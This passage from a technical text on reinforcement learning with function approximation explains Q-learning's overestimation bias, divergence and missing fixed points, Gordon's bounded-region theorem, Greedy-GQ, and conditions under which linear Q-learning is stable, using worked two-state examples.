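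With Q-values the limit is 2ε/(1−γ), or 40 times ε at γ = 0.95. This is slightly higher than the limit for state values because the program compares the Q-value estimates directly, without first multiplying their errors by γ. Computing ε requires knowing V*, but ε is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest Bellman residual, so the loss with state values is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times that residual.

Least-squares methods control an average error, which can hide a large error at a rare state. If one sample in 10,000 comes from a state whose value is estimated 100 too high, and all other estimates are exact, the root mean square error is only 1. A greedy policy that can reach this state may choose actions that lead there. Singh and Yee also warned that a small loss of discounted reward does not always mean the policy is close to succeeding. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away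 has a discounted value of about 0.006, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

### Why greedy choices favour overestimates

Each estimate is the true value plus an error. When several actions are equally good, their estimates differ only by their errors, so the greedy program takes the action with the largest error. Errors that average zero over all actions are therefore positive on average for the actions it chooses. Boyan and Moore's anti-optimal policy arose from the same preference for overestimated actions. A program that acts on its estimates can correct an overestimate by trying the action, but one that learns from a fixed record cannot if the record lacks the relevant transitions.

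Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. Suppose n actions have the same true value, and their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. If we divide the range from −ε to ε into fractions from 0 to 1, the largest of n such errors lies on average at n/(n+1). The expected error of the maximum is therefore

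−ε + 2ε × n/(n+1) = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

This overestimate is ε/3 for two actions and about 0.82ε for ten. Q-learning uses the maximum in its targets, so each target is too high by γ times this amount. If every step along a path adds the same error, the total approaches γ/(1−γ) times the error of a single maximum, a factor of 19 at γ = 0.95.

The excess can reverse the order of the values. Suppose the only reward is 1 for entering a goal, the program has ten actions, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. The action that enters the goal is worth 1. The best action one step earlier should be worth 0.95, but its target averages 0.95 × 1.082 = 1.03. The values then rise with distance from the goal instead of falling. With errors of this size at every step, Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail for any γ above about 0.92.

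Lowering the discount factor γ helps only up to a point, because it also makes the values of distant states nearly equal, and small errors can then reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz examined a case in which all values along a path are correct except the one furthest from the goal. With five actions, ε = 0.05 and a path of ten steps, γ has to lie between about 0.80 and 0.95. For a path of 60 steps, no discount factor works unless ε is below 0.0094, less than one per cent of the reward.

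They tested the effect on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal beyond an obstacle. The best of their six approximators, which fitted local polynomials to stored examples, failed completely at γ = 0.98. In one of the neural networks, estimates often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

These calculations describe an unfavourable case. In games, usually only a few moves are good, so the errors seldom change which move has the highest estimate, and the bias is small. Function approximation also tends to produce related errors for related actions. If all actions in a state have the same error, the maximum is no more biased than a single estimate.

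### Why stability does not remove the bias

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. All ten are worth zero. A program estimates each action's value by averaging four recorded outcomes. The highest of the ten estimates has an expected value of about 0.73. With a discount factor of 0.95, an earlier action that leads to this state then appears to be worth about 0.69 on average, so the program may prefer it to a certain reward of 0.5.

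Although averaging keeps every estimate within the range of possible returns, it cannot correct this bias. More data reduce it, but with 100 outcomes per action, the highest average is still about 0.15 too high.

Freezing the targets does not reduce overestimation either. Fitted Q iteration computes the ten averages in its first round and uses their maximum as a fixed target in the next. Waiting longer before recomputing the target does not change that maximum. *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation* says that replayed data and target networks make neural networks more stable, but it lists overestimation among the problems that remain.

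Gradient correction changes how the program reaches a solution. With a table and the same record, the projected error is zero only when each Q-value equals the average of its targets. The target for the earlier action still contains the maximum, so a gradient method that finds this solution gives the same estimate of 0.69.

Thrun and Schwartz suggested remedies for the bias itself, such as targets that include more observed rewards, or artificial training points with low values where data are sparse. In 2010, van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* proposed using two sets of estimates. The program uses one set to choose the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with ten actions, the second set's errors are independent of the choice, so the estimated value is zero on average.

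Double Q-learning can underestimate action values instead. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and errors in one set of estimates lead to the worse choice a tenth of the time, the average estimate of the best value is 0.9 instead of 1. Van Hasselt proved that the tabular version converges to the optimal policy. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning for control.

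### When no weights solve the equation

For a fixed policy, the TD fixed point exists whenever A is invertible. In control, T is defined by the best action under the current weights, so A changes with the weights. The projected equation may then have no solution.

A small change to the two-state example shows how. Each episode starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 with a reward of 1. In state 2 the program can stay, with feature 2, or end the episode, with feature 0, and neither action earns a reward. It chooses each with equal probability, so on average it stays once per episode. Ending the episode does not change the weight, because its feature is 0. The other updates divide equally between leaving state 1 and staying in state 2, as in the original example.

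The higher of the two Q-values in state 2 is 2θ if θ is positive and zero if θ is negative. The average Q-learning update is therefore proportional to

0.5 + 0.35θ for θ ≥ 0

0.5 − 2.5θ for θ < 0

Both expressions are always positive, so no weight is stationary and Q-learning diverges. If the reward for leaving state 1 is −1, the 0.5 becomes −0.5 and there are two solutions, −0.2 and about 1.43. Q-learning moves towards −0.2 if it starts below 1.43 and diverges if it starts above. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) analysed one-weight problems of this kind and showed that training with a fixed policy can leave the equation with no solution or several.

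A solution may also not exist because the greedy policy changes abruptly. When the ranking of two actions reverses, the program starts visiting other states, and the values that fit the new data can jump past the point where values and policy would agree. De Farias and van Roy (2001), in *On the existence of fixed points for approximate value iteration*, showed that approximate value iteration need not have a fixed point, but that a suitable class of randomised policies guarantees at least one. Under such policies, the probability of choosing each action changes gradually with the values, which removes the jumps.

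In Gordon's example with two paths, sarsa's shared cost estimate moved back and forth between 1.1 and 1.9. With a randomised policy that takes equally valued actions equally often, the estimate has a fixed point at 1.5. The values are then consistent with the policy, but the program still takes the higher-cost path half the time.

### Gordon's bounded region

In that example sarsa keeps switching policies, but its estimates stay bounded. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), Gordon proved that this holds generally for SARSA(0), the version with one-step targets. With probability one, the weights eventually approach a fixed bounded region, though they need not settle at a point within it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

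- The process has finitely many states and actions, and the rewards have bounded mean and variance.
- The program can reach every state, and each episode ends with probability one under any policy. Discounted problems meet the second condition once discounting is recast as a chance of ending.
- The approximation is linear, with independent features.
- The program follows one policy throughout each episode and changes it only between episodes. The policy usually takes the greedy action but tries every action with positive probability.
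- The step sizes follow the usual schedule, which the designer fixes in advance, and stay constant within an episode.

During an episode, SARSA(0) is ordinary TD(0) for the current policy. It learns from the states that policy visits, so the average update pulls the weights towards that policy's fixed point. Another episode may pull them towards a different fixed point. But there are only finitely many greedy policies, so there is a sphere large enough that when the weights are far outside it, every policy's update moves them inwards on average.

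Q-learning lacks this protection because its target uses the best action even when the program took another. Gordon's proof also covers the state-value algorithm behind Tesauro's backgammon program, but only with linear features, not the neural network Tesauro used. Gordon considered the bound too loose to give much reason to believe the estimates are useful. He expected much tighter bounds to be possible if only a few policies remained greedy after an initial period.

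### Greedy-GQ

To make Q-learning itself stable, Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*, extended TDC to a target policy that changes with the weights. Let φ be the features of the current state and action, and φ̂′ those of the next state with its best action according to θ. Their algorithm, Greedy-GQ, computes

δ = r + γθ·φ̂′ − θ·φ

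and makes the update

θ ← θ + α[δφ − γφ̂′(φ·w)]

The second vector w follows the same rule as in TDC. Without the term that contains w, the update is Q-learning. The algorithm descends on the mean squared projected Bellman error, with T now defined using the best action. Like the squared residual that Lee and Yang studied in control, this error is piecewise quadratic with kinks and not convex.

Maei and colleagues proved that the weights stay bounded and converge with probability one to the set of stationary points. The program must follow a fixed behaviour policy, with states drawn from that policy's long-run distribution, so it cannot act on what it learns. C must be invertible, and so must the matrix A for each policy that can be greedy. The step sizes must follow the usual schedule, with α/β approaching zero. Beyond these conditions, the features need only be bounded.

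In the changed two-state example with a reward of 1, Greedy-GQ converges even though the equation has no solution. The weight settles at θ = 0 because the projected error has a kink there and rises in both directions. The root mean square error at zero is only 12 per cent larger than at the best fit, θ = 0.2.

With a reward of −1, the result depends on the starting weight. The projected error is zero at weights of −0.2 and 1.43, and it peaks between them at a weight of zero. If the starting weight is positive, Greedy-GQ converges to 1.43, where the estimates have 4.2 times the error of the best fit. Q-learning would never settle there, but gradient descent can settle at either solution. In larger problems, the weights can also end up at a local minimum where the projected error is not zero. Maei and colleagues acknowledged that this makes it difficult to say how well the resulting policy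 performs.

They tested Greedy-GQ on the seven-state version of Baird's star problem, where it found the correct values and Q-learning diverged. The experiment tested stability under average updates, with constant step sizes that the theorem does not cover. Every reward in the problem is zero, so all policies are equally good and the experiment cannot show whether Greedy-GQ finds a better one.

### When plain Q-learning is stable

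Other researchers looked for conditions under which Q-learning with linear features needs no correction. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) proves convergence for a fixed training policy that tries every action. The theorem requires the features to match the sampling distribution in a particular way, and Mehta and Meyn describe the conditions as very difficult to verify.

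A program can also let its training policy follow its estimates. Suppose that in the changed two-state example it takes the action with the higher estimated value in state 2 with probability 0.95. If the weight is positive, the program stays 19 times per episode on average, so 95 per cent of the relevant updates come from state 2, and A is 0.145 instead of −0.35. The equation has a single solution for either reward, at about 0.34 when the reward is 1 and about −0.83 when it is −1. The program now mostly follows the policy that its targets assume, the condition under which TD(0) is stable.

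Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved a general result along these lines. The training policy is a smooth approximation to the greedy one. Apart from a small share of exploration, it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

exp(κQ(s,a)/√(1 + ‖θ‖²))

in the form that Mehta and Meyn use, restated here for rewards. A larger κ makes the policy greedier. The denominator offsets the growth of the Q-values as the weights grow, so the policy stays smooth even when the weights are large. If κ is large enough and the share of exploration small enough, the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound from any start, and the projected equation has a solution. Meyn left open whether the weights converge.

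Later work has mostly shown how much more convergence requires. According to *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025), a result from that year shows how fast the mean squared distance to a bounded set shrinks, but does not establish convergence to a particular solution.

Mehta and Meyn then found an example with two weights in which the features can represent the true Q-function exactly, but the projected equation has two solutions. Both solutions remain when Meyn's training policy is close to greedy. In ten runs from the same starting weights, one run approached a different solution from the other nine. Accurate features and bounded weights therefore do not ensure that Q-learning finds the true values. Mehta and Meyn also found two local minima of the mean squared Bellman error in an example, so switching to Baird's objective does not always avoid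 the problem.

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for convergence under a fixed sampling distribution. When the weights change, the best value in a state changes by a weighted average of the changes in its actions' values. The difference between the current weights and a solution therefore evolves as if some policy, possibly a randomised one, were choosing a matrix I − αA at every step. Lee and Lim measure the fastest growth that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If the difference shrinks even in that case, the equation has exactly one solution and the average updates converge to it exponentially fast. They also derive a finite-time error bound for updates from independent samples.

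Alternating between two matrices can enlarge an error that either alone would eventually shrink, so checking each policy separately is not enough. The condition is stricter than necessary, since Q-learning may never produce the worst sequence of matrices. In the changed two-state example with random training and a reward of −1, the matrix for staying has a growth factor of 1 + 0.35α, so the condition fails, but Q-learning still converges from any weight below 1.43 if the steps are small.

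Mehta and Meyn point out that convergence theory has limited value if nobody can assess the resulting policy. Q-learning provably converges with state aggregation, and they credit more recent work on this case with relaxing the original assumptions and deriving explicit bounds on the policy's performance from how the designer groups the states.
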